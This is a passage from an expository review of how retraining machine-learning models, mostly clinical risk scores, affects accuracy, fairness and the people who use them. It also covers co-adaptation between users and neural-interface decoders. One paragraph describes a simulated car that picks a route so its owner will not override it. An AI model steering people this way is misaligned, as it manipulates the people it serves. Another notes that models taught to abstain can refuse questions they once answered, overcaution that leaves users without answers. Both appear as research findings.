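### An update that adds laboratory results

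The updates so far all kept the same kinds of input. Hospitals also add new kinds of data, which some patients will not have. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to those patients, using records of 78,475 visits to the emergency department of a US academic hospital.

Three hours after a patient arrived, the models predicted whether the hospital would admit them. The old model used information such as age, vital signs and the urgency rating given on arrival. The researchers then trained two replacements on the same newer data. One used the old inputs, and the other also used laboratory results and an indicator of whether the patient had any. About 83% of visits had results by the three-hour point. The replacement with the old inputs served as a baseline because, as the credit test showed, any retraining changes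 some predictions.

Updating the model with laboratory results improved it overall. It ranked admitted patients above the others 80.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% after ordinary retraining. But it did much worse for patients without tests. The test set had about 23,600 visits and included 889 admitted patients who had no laboratory results. If staff reviewed the 20% of visits with the highest scores, they would see about 38 of these patients (4.2%), compared with about 167 (18.8%) after ordinary retraining.

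The list became better overall because it gained about three admitted patients with tests for every admitted patient without tests that it lost. But if the list is meant to draw attention to people whom nobody has examined closely yet, the update removes many of the patients it was most useful for.

Two separate mechanisms were at work. The first changes the order of patients who have no tests. In a linear model, the score is:

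score = *w*₁ × (original data) + *w*₂ × (1 if tested, 0 if not) + *w*₃ × (test results, if any) + a constant

For two patients without tests, the second and third terms are zero and the constant is the same, so their order depends only on *w*₁, the weights on the original data. But training estimates all the weights together. When test results carry some of the same information as an original feature, the weight on that feature can shrink, and the smaller weight also applies to patients who have no test results to make up for it.

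Age is the clearest example, as its weight fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Older patients were more likely to have had tests, so the laboratory data probably now provide some of the information that age used to provide. Suppose that, of two patients without tests, one is older by one standard deviation and the other has worse vital signs, which add 0.50 points. The older patient ranks higher by 0.05 points with the original weight on age but lower by 0.09 points with the new one, although nothing new is known about either patient.

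Among pairs of patients without tests, the update misordered 5.7% of the pairs that the old version had ordered correctly, compared with 4.0% for ordinary retraining. It corrected some old mistakes, but on balance it ordered these patients slightly worse. When Siddappa and colleagues instead added the text of X-ray reports to a model that predicted intensive care or death, predictions did not improve and there was almost no extra reordering. This fits the explanation, since adding uninformative data should not change the model's other weights much.

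The second mechanism moves patients without tests down the list as a group, because the model learned that they are probably at lower risk. This accounts for most of the loss of alerts. When the researchers added only the indicator, the order of these patients hardly changed, but the list included just 9.6% of those who were admitted, compared with 11.6% when they added results without the indicator.

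These patients were at lower risk on average, as the model predicted. The hospital admitted 22.7% of them, while ordinary retraining predicted 33.9% and the update predicted 26.7%. The update therefore estimated risk more accurately for the patients it dropped from the list.

The model may also have learned from doctors' judgments. Siddappa and colleagues point out that a doctor may order tests because she already expects to admit the patient. A list based on such a model partly reflects what she has already decided, as the first version of the sepsis score seems to have done.

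The pattern does not depend entirely on doctors' intentions. With intensive care or death as the outcome, the updated model's list of the top 5% caught 22.7% of the critically ill patients who had no tests, compared with 30.7% after ordinary retraining. Here the laboratory values caused the loss and the indicator made almost no difference, so leaving out the indicator may not fix the problem. This result is less certain because each test set contained only about 24 such patients.

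### A second hospital and a simple repair

Siddappa and colleagues repeated the test on 100,000 stays at a hospital in another city. They wrote down four predictions before training any model there, and all four held. They also tested a repair that changes the list but not the model. It reserves a share of the places for patients without tests, equal to the share they had after ordinary retraining. This amounts to setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without tests.

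Share of admitted patients on the top-20% list:

| | First hospital: without tests | First hospital: all | Second hospital: without tests | Second hospital: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 18.8% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 37.8% |
| Update with laboratory results | 4.2% | 38.4% | 4.9% | 40.6% |
| Same update, separate thresholds | 18.7% | 38.1% | 22.4% | 40.1% |

Separate thresholds restored almost all the lost alerts and kept most of the overall gain, but they do not ensure that alerts are divided fairly among patients without tests. At the first hospital, the list caught 11.7% of admitted Black patients without tests, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining. Under the plain update, it had caught 4.2% of admitted patients without tests across all races. Someone also has to choose the reserved share, and copying the old one preserves any unfairness in it.

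Methods that change the model worked less well. One version froze the old model and added a separate term for laboratory results, so patients without tests had to stay in the same order relative to one another. Within that group, the new model was perfectly compatible with the old one, but the list included only 7.3% of the group's admitted patients because patients with tests moved above them. A group's compatibility score can therefore be perfect even when staff no longer see most of its patients.

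The extra reshuffling occurred mainly in linear models. Models built from decision trees, which can treat patients with and without tests separately, showed little of it at the first hospital. But they lost the alerts too. The share of admitted patients without tests who were on the list fell from 20.3% to 6.0%.

The updates were simulated, so the missed alerts harmed nobody. In a real emergency department, a doctor might notice an ill patient without a list. The danger is greatest if she relies on the list to identify some of the patients she has not examined, and nobody tells her that the updated list rarely includes them.

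### Whose predictions change most

Retraining can also affect some groups of patients more than others when the inputs stay the same. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) used data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted whether a patient would have a week with more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. The researchers divided the data into six periods and retrained the model after each one.

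Up to 7% of predictions changed between one version and the next. These changes include both corrections and new errors. Predictions were less stable for older children, girls, and children from families with lower incomes or less education. By one measure, 4.2% of older children had unstable predictions, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. The figures were 5.4% for children from lower-income households and 3.6% for those from higher-income households.

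The gaps for sex and education were below one percentage point, or only a few patients in a sample of this size. The model was also weak. At best, it ranked high-risk weeks above others only about 65% of the time, and a weak model has many borderline cases that could be classified either way. Still, Bilionis and colleagues found that overall accuracy did not always reveal these differences, which gives developers a reason to check stability by group.

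The choice of training data also mattered. Retraining on all past data gave the most stable predictions and was among the most accurate methods. Retraining on only the latest period gave less stable predictions, which were no more accurate than the old model's.

### Penalising new errors during training

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. A common choice is *L* = −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a "dissonance" penalty that takes the old version into account:

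total loss = *L* + λ × 1[old version correct] × *L*

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 if it did not. The developer chooses λ. If λ is 1, the loss doubles on cases the old version got right. For example, if the new version gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 when the old version was wrong and 1.02 when the old version was right, so training adjusts the model more strongly in the second case.

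Bansal and colleagues also tried two variants in which the new version learns from the old version's predictions:

- Imitation: λ × *L*(old version's prediction, new version's prediction), for every case.
- Strict imitation: the same penalty, but only for cases the old version got right.

The penalties at first raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy much more. A developer can therefore remove some, but not all, of the new errors without losing much accuracy.

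Later tests of the basic penalty gave mixed results. Srivastava and colleagues found that it improved both accuracy and compatibility when they retrained an image classifier on data with swapped labels for cars and trucks, but accuracy on those two classes stayed below the level reached with clean labels. Yan and colleagues tested the same form of penalty on larger sets of images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images, it reduced new errors only from 6.4% to 5.7% of all cases. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, new errors rose from 7.8% to 11.1%. Yan and colleagues found it hard to choose a λ large enough to matter without causing the network to memorise its training images. A network that has memorised them makes few mistakes on them, so the penalty has little effect.

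### Copying the old version where it was right

Yan and colleagues had more success with a method called focal distillation. It penalises the distance between the two versions' raw scores, and gives more weight to cases that the old version got right:

total loss = *L* + (α + β × 1[old version correct]) × distance between the versions' scores

With α set to 1 and β to 5, the new version follows the old one six times as strongly where the old one was right as where it was wrong. In a test that trained the same type of network twice on ImageNet, the method cut new errors from 6.4% to 2.4% of all cases. The overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%.

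The method that worked best copies some of the old version's mistakes, because it trains the new version to imitate the old one on all the cases. The strict variant and the basic penalty are meant to avoid this by ignoring the cases the old version got wrong. But when Yan and colleagues applied focal distillation only to the cases the old version got right, new errors fell only to 5.3%, and the overall error rate rose to 31.5%. They concluded that the new version has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the cases.

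Using their figures, we can divide the new version's errors on ImageNet into new errors and errors that the old version also made. The table gives both as percentages of all images, with ordinary training first and focal distillation second.

| Update | New errors | Errors both versions make | Extra shared errors for each new error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 6.4 → 2.4 | 23.9 → 28.1 | 1.0 |
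| Larger network | 4.9 → 2.9 | 21.0 → 23.6 | 1.3 |
| Larger network and more data | 3.6 → 2.4 | 20.3 → 25.5 | 4.7 |

In the first row, focal distillation leaves about one old error uncorrected for each new error it avoids. That helps a doctor who already overrides the old errors, but not a newcomer who accepts everything the model outputs. The ratio is much worse in the last row, where almost five old errors remain for each new one avoided. A developer loses more by keeping the new version close to the old one when the new version could have learned more.

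The objection also applies when the labels are wrong. All these methods count the old version's prediction as correct if it matches the recorded label. If that label came from a mistaken override, they may train the new version to keep a wrong answer.

Some methods do better on accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) looked at updates that add new categories, which tend to crowd out the old ones. Its method favours the old categories during training and has the new version learn from both the old version and a fresh model trained on all the categories. On ImageNet it reduced new errors from 9.2% to 6.1%, while the overall error rate stayed at about 33%. The fresh model covers the categories missing from the old version's training, but it is an extra model to train.

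Developers can also average the predictions of many networks, which evens out random differences between training runs. Yan and colleagues used 16 networks for the old version and 16 for the new one, and new errors fell to 1.7% with no loss of accuracy. But each prediction then takes about 16 times as much computing, and the developer must have built the old version the same way.

### Keeping a risk ranking stable

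For models that rank patients, Ötles and colleagues add their own score to the training formula:

total loss = α × *L* + (1 − α) × (1 − rank-based compatibility)

α sets the balance between the two aims. The count of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps, which standard training methods cannot handle, so a smooth approximation replaces the count.

They tested this on predictions of death in hospital for intensive-care patients, training the old version on data from 1,000 patients and the new one on data from 5,000. With equal weight on the two aims, compatibility rose from 0.947 to 0.966, meaning that the update misordered 3.4% of the pairs the old version had ordered correctly, down from 5.3%. The test was fairly strict because the researchers chose each ordinary update from 150 candidates, and even the best of those could not match the update trained on both aims.

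The model's ranking performance fell by 0.009 on a scale where chance is 0.50. The drop was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a loss of up to 0.030, so the method may make the model's ranking worse.

In the emergency-department study, Siddappa and colleagues found a clearer drawback to the same kind of loss. It reduced the update's ranking performance from about 0.80 to 0.79. Among patients without tests, the update trained with this loss corrected only about 5.6% of the pairs that the old version had ordered wrongly, compared with 14.2% for the plain update. The compatibility score does not measure these corrections because it excludes the old version's mistakes. The share of admitted patients without tests on the top-20% list rose from 4.2% to 11.3%, still well below the share reached with separate thresholds.

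### Updates to language models

Developers update language models often, and the new versions also get some things wrong that the old ones got right. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of four families of openly available models, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The models were small by 2026 standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters in the main tests. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. One version of Qwen correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

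Sheng and Lu tried to predict such failures without knowing the right answers, using the model's confidence and several measures of how much the new version differed from the old one. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every task and every update, and combining several signals rarely improved on the best single one.

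Other researchers try to prevent the new errors. Schumann and colleagues blend the weights of the old and new models, according to *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of what users lose on individual queries when a developer replaces a search component. Echterhoff and colleagues train an adapter that makes one model version more compatible with another.

A developer can also set a firm limit on new errors instead of only penalizing them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this for a system that answers questions about images and has to learn when to decline. Teaching a model to decline can make it refuse questions that it used to answer correctly. The method leaves the answers unchanged and adds only the option of declining. The developer sets the threshold for declining by checking on separate images how many correct answers the system would lose.

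Sheng and Lu propose keeping the old version running and sending it the cases where the new one seems likely to fail. They have shown only that this can work in principle, and it requires access to the models' internal calculations, which vendors of closed models usually do not provide. Some of what users know about the old version would still apply. But they would be working with a mixture of two models, and unless the system showed which one had answered, they would have to learn where the mixture fails.

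## Theory: a person and a model that correct for each other at the same time

Tests on stored data leave out how a person reacts to each update and how that reaction affects the next one. A small mathematical model can include both. The one below is an illustration with made-up numbers. It does not come from any study, and it greatly simplifies how people behave.

### One update and one old habit

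A hospital uses a machine-learning model to suggest how long to book the operating theatre for an operation that takes 100 minutes. The model suggests 90 minutes. The scheduler has noticed that its suggestions are too short, so she adds 10 minutes and books the right amount of time.

The developer then retrains the model on the true durations, and it now suggests 100. If the scheduler still adds 10, she books 110. This double correction makes her bookings worse than they were before the retraining, even though the model is now correct.

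She can see that operations finish early. Suppose that at the end of each month she halves the error in her bookings. She is off by 10 minutes in the first month after the update, then by 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. The harm fades without anyone else stepping in, but every later update that shifts the model's suggestions starts a new series of errors.

### When the bookings become the labels

Now suppose that the developer has no record of the true durations and uses the booked times as labels. The model's error is *g* minutes, and the scheduler's correction is *c* minutes. The model suggests 100 + *g* and she books 100 + *g* + *c*, so the error in her booking is *g* + *c*. At the end of each month, the developer retrains the model on the booked times, and the scheduler adjusts her correction at the same time.

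Retraining moves the model's suggestion some of the way towards the booking. The gap between them is *c*, so the model's new error is:

*g*′ = *g* + *m* × *c*

Here *m* is the model's learning rate. At 0 the model stays as it is, and at 1 it reproduces last month's bookings exactly.

Meanwhile, the scheduler compares her bookings with how long the operations took and removes a share *k* of the error:

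*c*′ = *c* − *k* × (*g* + *c*)

In an example with *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, *g* starts at −10 and *c* at 10. In the first month she books the right number, 100, so she keeps her correction at 10 while the model learns to suggest 100. In the second month she therefore books 110. At the end of that month, the developer trains the model on those bookings, so it suggests 110, and at the same time she cuts her correction to 5. In the third month she books 115. The model then learns to suggest 115 while she changes her correction to −2.5, so in the fourth month she books 112.5.

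The errors in her bookings, in minutes, run 0, +10, +15, +12.5, +3.75, −6.875. They keep swinging between about 15 minutes too long and 15 minutes too short without shrinking, and each full cycle takes just under nine months.

The determinant of the two rules together is the factor by which they shrink or stretch a range of possible starting points each month. It equals 1 − *k*(1 − *m*). When *m* = 1, the determinant is 1 for any *k*, so the swings never shrink. When *m* is between 0 and 1, and *k* is above 0 and at most 1, the determinant is below 1. The other conditions for stability also hold there, so the errors die down, and the pair can settle only where the model is right and the scheduler adds nothing. If *m* were 1, a scheduler who never revised her habit (*k* = 0) and added 10 minutes to whatever the model suggested would push the bookings up by another 10 minutes each month.

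### Why the errors swing

The model and the scheduler both behave sensibly, but delay causes each to correct for behavior that the other has already changed. The model learns from bookings that contain last month's correction, while the scheduler reacts to errors she made with last month's suggestion.

Changing only the timing confirms this. If the scheduler works with the new suggestions and revises her correction once before the developer collects any labels, the determinant becomes 1 − *k*, or 0.5 in the example, and the swings die down even when *m* = 1.

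A longer wait helps more. If she has time for four revisions between updates, her correction falls from 10 minutes to about 0.6 before the developer trains the model again. The next update then causes an error of 1.25 minutes instead of 15.

That result assumes the developer trains only on the latest bookings. If he trains on all the bookings since the previous update, he includes those she made while her correction was out of date, and the next error is 4.5 minutes. The decisions people make just after an update are the most likely to contain a double correction, so a developer who has to use decisions as labels could leave those out.

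### Smaller steps

The developer can also slow the model's adjustment by lowering *m*, so that each retraining moves it only part of the way towards the new data. The table gives the error in the bookings, in minutes, for *k* = 0.5.

| Month | True durations as labels, *m* = 1 | Bookings as labels, *m* = 1 | Bookings as labels, *m* = 0.5 | Bookings as labels, *m* = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
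| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | −6.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | −14.1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −14.2 | −2.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −7.3 | −3.2 | 1.3 |

With *m* = 0.125, the bookings are never off by more than about 2 minutes, and the person and the model settle fastest. In general, the best rate is *k*/4. At higher rates the errors oscillate, and at lower rates the model takes longer to correct its own fault.

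Smaller retraining steps spread the error over more months, though, without reducing the total. Each month the scheduler lowers her correction by *k* times the error in her bookings. For the correction to fall from 10 minutes to zero, the monthly errors must add up to 10/*k*, which is 20 minutes. In every column except the one that never settles, they add up to exactly that in the long run, with underbookings counted as negative.

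Spreading the errors out helps if large errors do disproportionate harm. An operating theatre can absorb a 2-minute error, but a patient may lose their slot because of a 15-minute one. However, Biswas and colleagues found that small errors are less likely to change people's minds. If the scheduler ignores small errors, *k* is in effect lower for them and the total error grows. To bring the total below 20 minutes, she would have to learn about the update from something other than her own mistakes.

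### Interfaces in which both sides learn

Engineers who build devices controlled by brain or muscle signals regularly deal with this kind of loop. An algorithm called a decoder turns the signals into the movement of something such as a cursor or an artificial hand. The user learns which signals produce which movements, while the decoder recalibrates to fit the user.

*A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2017) gave the first general theory of such a pair. It modelled the human and the machine as two simple linear learners that share one measure of error. In simulations, the two easily stalled or lost coordination at some settings, but they quickly learned to work together across a broad range of intermediate learning rates for the machine. This range hardly depended on the human. In an experiment where people steered a cursor under distortion,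 intermediate rates also gave the best performance and the best ratings.

In the theatre example, the best rate also lies between the extremes, but it depends on how fast the scheduler learns. Under Müller and colleagues' model, a developer who doesn't know how quickly users adapt could pick a middling rate and expect it to suit most people, but in the theatre example she would have to measure *k* first.

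Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, took the theory further by treating user and decoder as two players in a game. In the simplest version, *E* is how strongly the user's muscles respond to a target at position *τ*, and *D* is how far the decoder moves the cursor for a given muscle signal. Each side adjusts its own setting to lower its own cost:

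user's cost = (*D* × *E* × *τ* − *τ*)² + λ*E*²

decoder's cost = (*D* × *E* × *τ* − *τ*)² + λ*D*²

The first term is the tracking error and the second is a penalty for effort. Without the penalty, many pairs of settings would do equally well, because doubling *E* and halving *D* leaves the cursor where it was, and nothing would hold the two sides at one pair. With the penalty they can settle, but the cursor stops short of the target. If λ is 0.25 and the target is at 1, it stops at 0.75.

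Madduri found that with a penalty of 0.5, the pair settles as long as each side's learning rate is between 0 and 1, and took this as a sign that a mismatch in speed can prevent the two from settling. The formula only weakly supports that interpretation. At exactly this penalty, a small change in one side's setting does not alter the other side's next step near the resting point, so the result limits each rate separately without restricting how the two compare.

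### Fourteen people and a cursor

The experiment is better evidence about speed. Madduri's team put 64 electrodes on the forearms of 14 people with no known motor disorders. The participants used their muscles to make a cursor follow a target that moved unpredictably in two dimensions. Their methods varied widely. Some used the wrist like a joystick, some opened and closed a fist, and some pointed a finger.

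Each participant completed 16 five-minute trials. The decoder started each trial from one of two random settings and updated itself about every 18 seconds. At each update, it calculated which settings would have best fitted the previous 20 seconds, then moved a quarter of the way towards them in the slow condition (*m* = 0.25) or three-quarters in the fast condition (*m* = 0.75). The researchers also compared a low and a high penalty on the decoder's effort. Each participant did all eight combinations of starting setting, speed and penalty twice.

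Tracking improved during the trials, and significantly more with the slow decoder. Neither the starting settings nor the penalty detectably affected tracking. In pilot tests, a rate of 0.5 did about as well as 0.25, so the harm seems to begin somewhere above 0.5. The team tried nothing slower than 0.25, so these results cannot confirm that very slow decoders also do badly.

The researchers also estimated how the participants changed. For each stretch of about 20 seconds, they fitted a linear formula, the user's "encoder," that predicted muscle activity from the positions and velocities of the target and cursor. The encoders changed less during trials with the fast decoder. Madduri suggests the decoder may have changed too quickly for people to keep up.

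A high penalty produced a weaker decoder, and participants then used more muscle effort to follow the target about as well as before. Tracking error alone would not have revealed this extra effort. When the decoder was stronger, some participants relaxed and kept the cursor at the same speed, others kept up their effort and moved it faster, and the rest did some of both.

Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that the framework and experiment appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and that the team sees them as a principled replacement for designing such interfaces ad hoc. A later thesis from the same university, *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* (2026), extended the task by having people track a target and make discrete choices at the same time. In that task too, how fast users learned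 depended on how the decoder adapted.

### Waggoner's objection

In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) challenges the claim that people learned less with the fast decoder. Waggoner accepts that the decoder's settings affected how person and machine performed together, but argues that the data are not enough to isolate the user's own adaptation.

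The estimated encoder depends on how the person responds and on the situations the person faces, which the decoder influences. Suppose someone tenses in proportion to the cursor's distance from the target up to 5 centimetres, and no harder beyond that. If a poorly fitted decoder keeps the cursor 10 centimetres away much of the time, a straight line fitted to the data will show a weaker response than it would with a good decoder, even though the person responds to distance in the same way.

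Waggoner also proves that two users who behave differently can produce the same series of encoders. In the proof, one user never changes, while the other's responses vary within each stretch of data. These variations cancel out in the fitted formula, so both users produce the same constant estimate.

Waggoner's conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows that real changes in a person can go undetected, but not that a person who stays the same can seem to change. If a user's responses were fixed and perfectly linear, every stretch of data with enough variety would yield the same encoder, whatever the decoder did. An unchanged user can seem to change only if their responses are non-linear, as in the 5-centimetre example, or noisy in certain ways. Human muscles are probably both, so the objection is reasonable, but how much of the measured change it explains is unknown.

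Two of the findings do not depend on the encoders. People tracked the target better with the slow decoder, and they made smaller errors in the second half of the session than in the first, with the same eight combinations of settings. The decoder started afresh in every trial, so the improvement between the halves most likely came from the participants. The objection does affect the more interesting claim, that a fast decoder holds back the person's learning. Madduri's team does not appear to have published a reply.

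To settle the matter, Waggoner suggests that researchers could add small random changes to the decoder and measure how people respond, run longer experiments with fewer fresh starts, or assume a more restricted model of how the user learns. *Adaptation to random and systematic errors* (Johnson, Kording and colleagues, 2017) is a precedent for the first idea. It used random disturbances to measure how far people adapt from one trial to the next. In the theatre example, this would mean measuring *k*.

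Override logs have the same weakness. Suppose doctors overrode 20% of a model's suggestions before an update and 12% after it. These percentages don't show whether the doctors learned to trust the new version more or are applying their old rule to suggestions that trigger it less often. In the second case, their mental models are as outdated as before.

### From a cursor to a risk score

The strongest reason to apply this research to overrides is that both situations have two learners, each reacting to what the other did a little earlier. Several differences limit which findings apply to overrides.

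Madduri's decoder learned by assuming that the user always wanted to move towards the target, whose position the computer knew, so a participant's mistakes were not treated as correct when the decoder was updated. This makes the experiment closer to the hospital that retrains on true durations than to the one that retrains on bookings, and it doesn't test the endless swings at the second hospital. A readmission model that learns from recorded readmissions is also mostly like the first hospital, while a sepsis model whose labels depend on what clinicians ordered is partly like the second.

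Participants controlling a cursor also got feedback much faster than the doctor with the readmission model does. The screen refreshed 60 times a second and the decoder updated every 18 seconds, so a participant saw over 1,000 new cursor positions between updates. The doctor waits 30 days to learn one patient's outcome, and may override only a few suggestions a month. Her model changes far less often than a decoder does, but she may still get less useful feedback between updates than the participants did.

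The participants had to keep practising because the cursor moved only when they did something. A doctor can accept a risk score without thinking about it, so she can keep an outdated rule for months without testing it. But someone can tell her in a sentence that the model no longer underestimates risk in young patients, while a participant can't be told in words how to adjust a forearm muscle.

Finally, each decoder served one person, while a hospital model serves many. If the developer pools everyone's bookings, the model learns the average correction. If one scheduler adds 10 minutes and nine others add nothing, the first retraining with *m* = 1 moves the suggestions by only 1 minute. The loop is strong only when many people make the same correction, which is likely when the model has an obvious fault.

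Together, the interface studies make it plausible that retraining can change a model faster than its users can adapt, and that this worsens the joint performance of the users and the model. The studies don't provide a usable figure for how often to retrain a risk score.

### Choosing a pace for retraining

The extreme form of slow retraining is to choose one good model and never retrain it. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) gives a theoretical argument for this. Under the assumptions of its framework, a decoder that adapts along with the user can never do better than the best possible fixed decoder combined with the best possible learning by the user. People also benefit from stability. *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) reports that people who practice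 for a long time with an unchanging brain interface develop a skill that they quickly recover each day, while users of interfaces controlled by body movements struggled when the decoder adapted rapidly.

But someone has to find that best fixed decoder at the outset, and it has to remain the best. Brain signals can drift within minutes, and Madduri and colleagues cite work in which continual updates maintained performance despite the drift. Many of the most successful implanted interfaces adapt quickly. Madduri's thesis suggests that the forearm experiment may have found otherwise because its participants were beginners, and experienced users may learn at a different speed. Hospitals face the same choice over longer periods. A frozen model avoids double correction, but it becomes less accurate as patients and practices change, and each new user has to learn its existing faults.

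The right interval between updates depends on how many informative cases people see in that time, so the calendar alone is a poor guide. Suppose a doctor needed 45 cases to relearn where a readmission model fails, about as many as the worker in the Marvin game needed. If she saw two relevant patients a week, she would need about 23 weeks, plus 30 days to learn the last patient's outcome. A hospital that retrained every three months would change the model again before she was halfway through relearning, while one that retrained every two years would give her about a year and a half to use what she had learned.

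Smaller steps work better for continuous outputs than for on-or-off ones. If a developer averages an old and a new estimate of how long an operation takes, the estimate changes gradually. But if averaging an old and a new risk score moves a patient across the alert threshold, the doctor sees the alert switch on or off, however small the step was.

In Orange's *Co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, François Bourquin, an AI specialist at the telecoms company, argues for slowing down: "It's the machine that waits, period." He suggests that a small group should learn alongside a trial version before everyone else gets it. The trial could catch faults in the model, but other users would still have to relearn how it behaves, since the group's experience does not update their mental models.

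### Letting the model allow for the person

Instead of slowing retraining down, a developer could design it around the person's expected reaction. *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* tests this in simulation, using an update rule that accounts for the user changing too. The simulated pair adapted better as a result.

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) applies a similar idea to overrides. In its model, the machine proposes an action and the person either lets it happen or overrides it, which takes effort. The person overrides only if the expected gain outweighs that effort. The machine sees the override only afterwards, and uses it to learn how this person makes decisions.

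Their example is a self-driving car that takes its owner to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where the owner will take the wheel, stop for doughnuts and regret it later. A car that has learned this can choose a slightly longer route that avoids the shop, and the owner may accept the detour because overriding it isn't worth the trouble. In simulations, the machine could infer a person's weaknesses and steer that person towards better decisions.

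Retraining can use the idea that an override is evidence about the person, and not automatically the right answer. The model would then avoid copying the scheduler's correction, and it was this copying that caused the endless swings. However, Çelikok and colleagues tested only simulated people, who assumed that the machine would agree with them from the next step onwards. They did not test people who revise their habits after each update.

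A model that corrects for a person's habit can also preserve it. If the model offset the 10 minutes the scheduler adds, it would keep suggesting 90. Her bookings would be right, so she would have no reason to stop adding 10 minutes, and retraining would have no error to correct. If the hospital gave the same suggestions to a colleague who adds nothing, his operations would overrun by 10 minutes.

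## Retraining on decisions that people made with the model's help

When a hospital trains a scheduling model on booked times, it treats its schedulers' decisions as the truth. Many organisations do something similar because finding the real answer is expensive or slow. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, give the example of a company that trains a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses. Some of the diagnoses are wrong, but checking each one might take several specialists, so the company uses them all. Once doctors start working with the model, its suggestions influence their diagnoses, and the company trains the next version on these joint decisions. It also tests that version against them, so it knows how often the model and the doctors agree but not how often they are right.

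### The curve from model quality to joint quality

Sühr and colleagues describe this process with a curve that they call the collaborative characteristic function. For each level of model quality, it gives the average quality of the decisions that people make with the model's help:

joint quality = model quality + what people add

Both qualities are measured against the truth, which the company cannot see. People can make the results worse, and their effect can vary with the quality of the model.

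A curve can show how the quality of the decisions people make with the model's help (vertical axis) depends on the quality of the model alone (horizontal axis). The two are equal along the 45-degree line. If retraining reproduces these joint decisions perfectly, the next model is exactly as good as the decisions were. Each version is therefore better than the last wherever the curve lies above the line, because people improve on the model's suggestions. If the curve lies below the line, people make the suggestions worse, and the next model learns from those worse decisions.

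Retraining stops changing the model's quality at a stable point, where the curve meets the line. A continuous curve has at least one such point and may have several. Suppose a steadily rising curve meets the line at 60%, 75% and 90%, and lies below it between the first two points and above it between the last two. A company that starts with a 74% model will fall towards 60%, and one that starts with a 76% model will rise towards 90%. At both 60% and 90%, the model matches its users' decisions perfectly, so the company cannot tell from the labels which of the two it has reached.

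In practice, retraining is imperfect and can lose some of what people add. If people improve on each version by 2 percentage points but the next version falls 3 points short of their decisions, quality drops by 1 point each round.

### Six models and a knapsack

Sühr and colleagues measured part of such a curve with a puzzle that has a known best answer. Each puzzle showed 18 items with weights and values, and participants had three minutes to pack the most valuable selection into a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. In all, 1,408 people in the UK completed ten puzzles each. The researchers excluded 119 for reloading the page or using the back button, leaving 1,289.

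Participants who worked alone produced solutions worth 90.9% of the best possible value on average. Others saw suggestions from one of six models. People scored 89.4% with the weakest model, whose own solutions scored 72%, and 92.6% with the strongest, whose own solutions scored 92%. A model that scored 20 points higher therefore raised people's scores by only about 3 points. People may have done slightly worse with the weakest model than with no model, but that difference could be due to chance.

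The curve was well above the 45-degree line for the weakest model and roughly met it at 92%, where people's improvement on the model was too small to distinguish from zero. If we draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve, a company that started with the 72% model would reach 89.4% after one retraining, 92.2% after two and 92.6% after three.

That path is a projection, because the researchers never retrained a model on participants' answers during the experiment. That would have required a new round for each version, so they trained all six models on optimal solutions instead. They checked afterwards that models trained on the participants' answers could reach similar quality. But a model that learns from people may also pick up their typical mistakes, which other people might find harder to spot.

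The puzzle also made improvement likely. People could do well without the model, and the screen showed the value of both their own solution and the suggested one. A doctor has no such display of how good each diagnosis is. Even with these values shown, some people submitted a solution worth less than the suggestion. As the models got better, people followed them more often, but those who didn't were more likely to submit a solution worse than the suggestion. Keeping the better of the two solutions would have raised the whole curve.

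### How far suggestions pull the labels

In some tasks people follow suggestions much more closely. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara asked 410 online workers to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. A language model suggested tags to some workers but not to a control group. A quote received a tag if at least three of five workers chose it.

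The suggestions significantly changed which tags the quotes received. When the researchers scored the model against labels that workers had produced with its help, its measured performance rose significantly, although the model had not changed. The workers were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. The themes were open to interpretation, so the suggestions probably influenced workers more than they would in a task with clear right answers.

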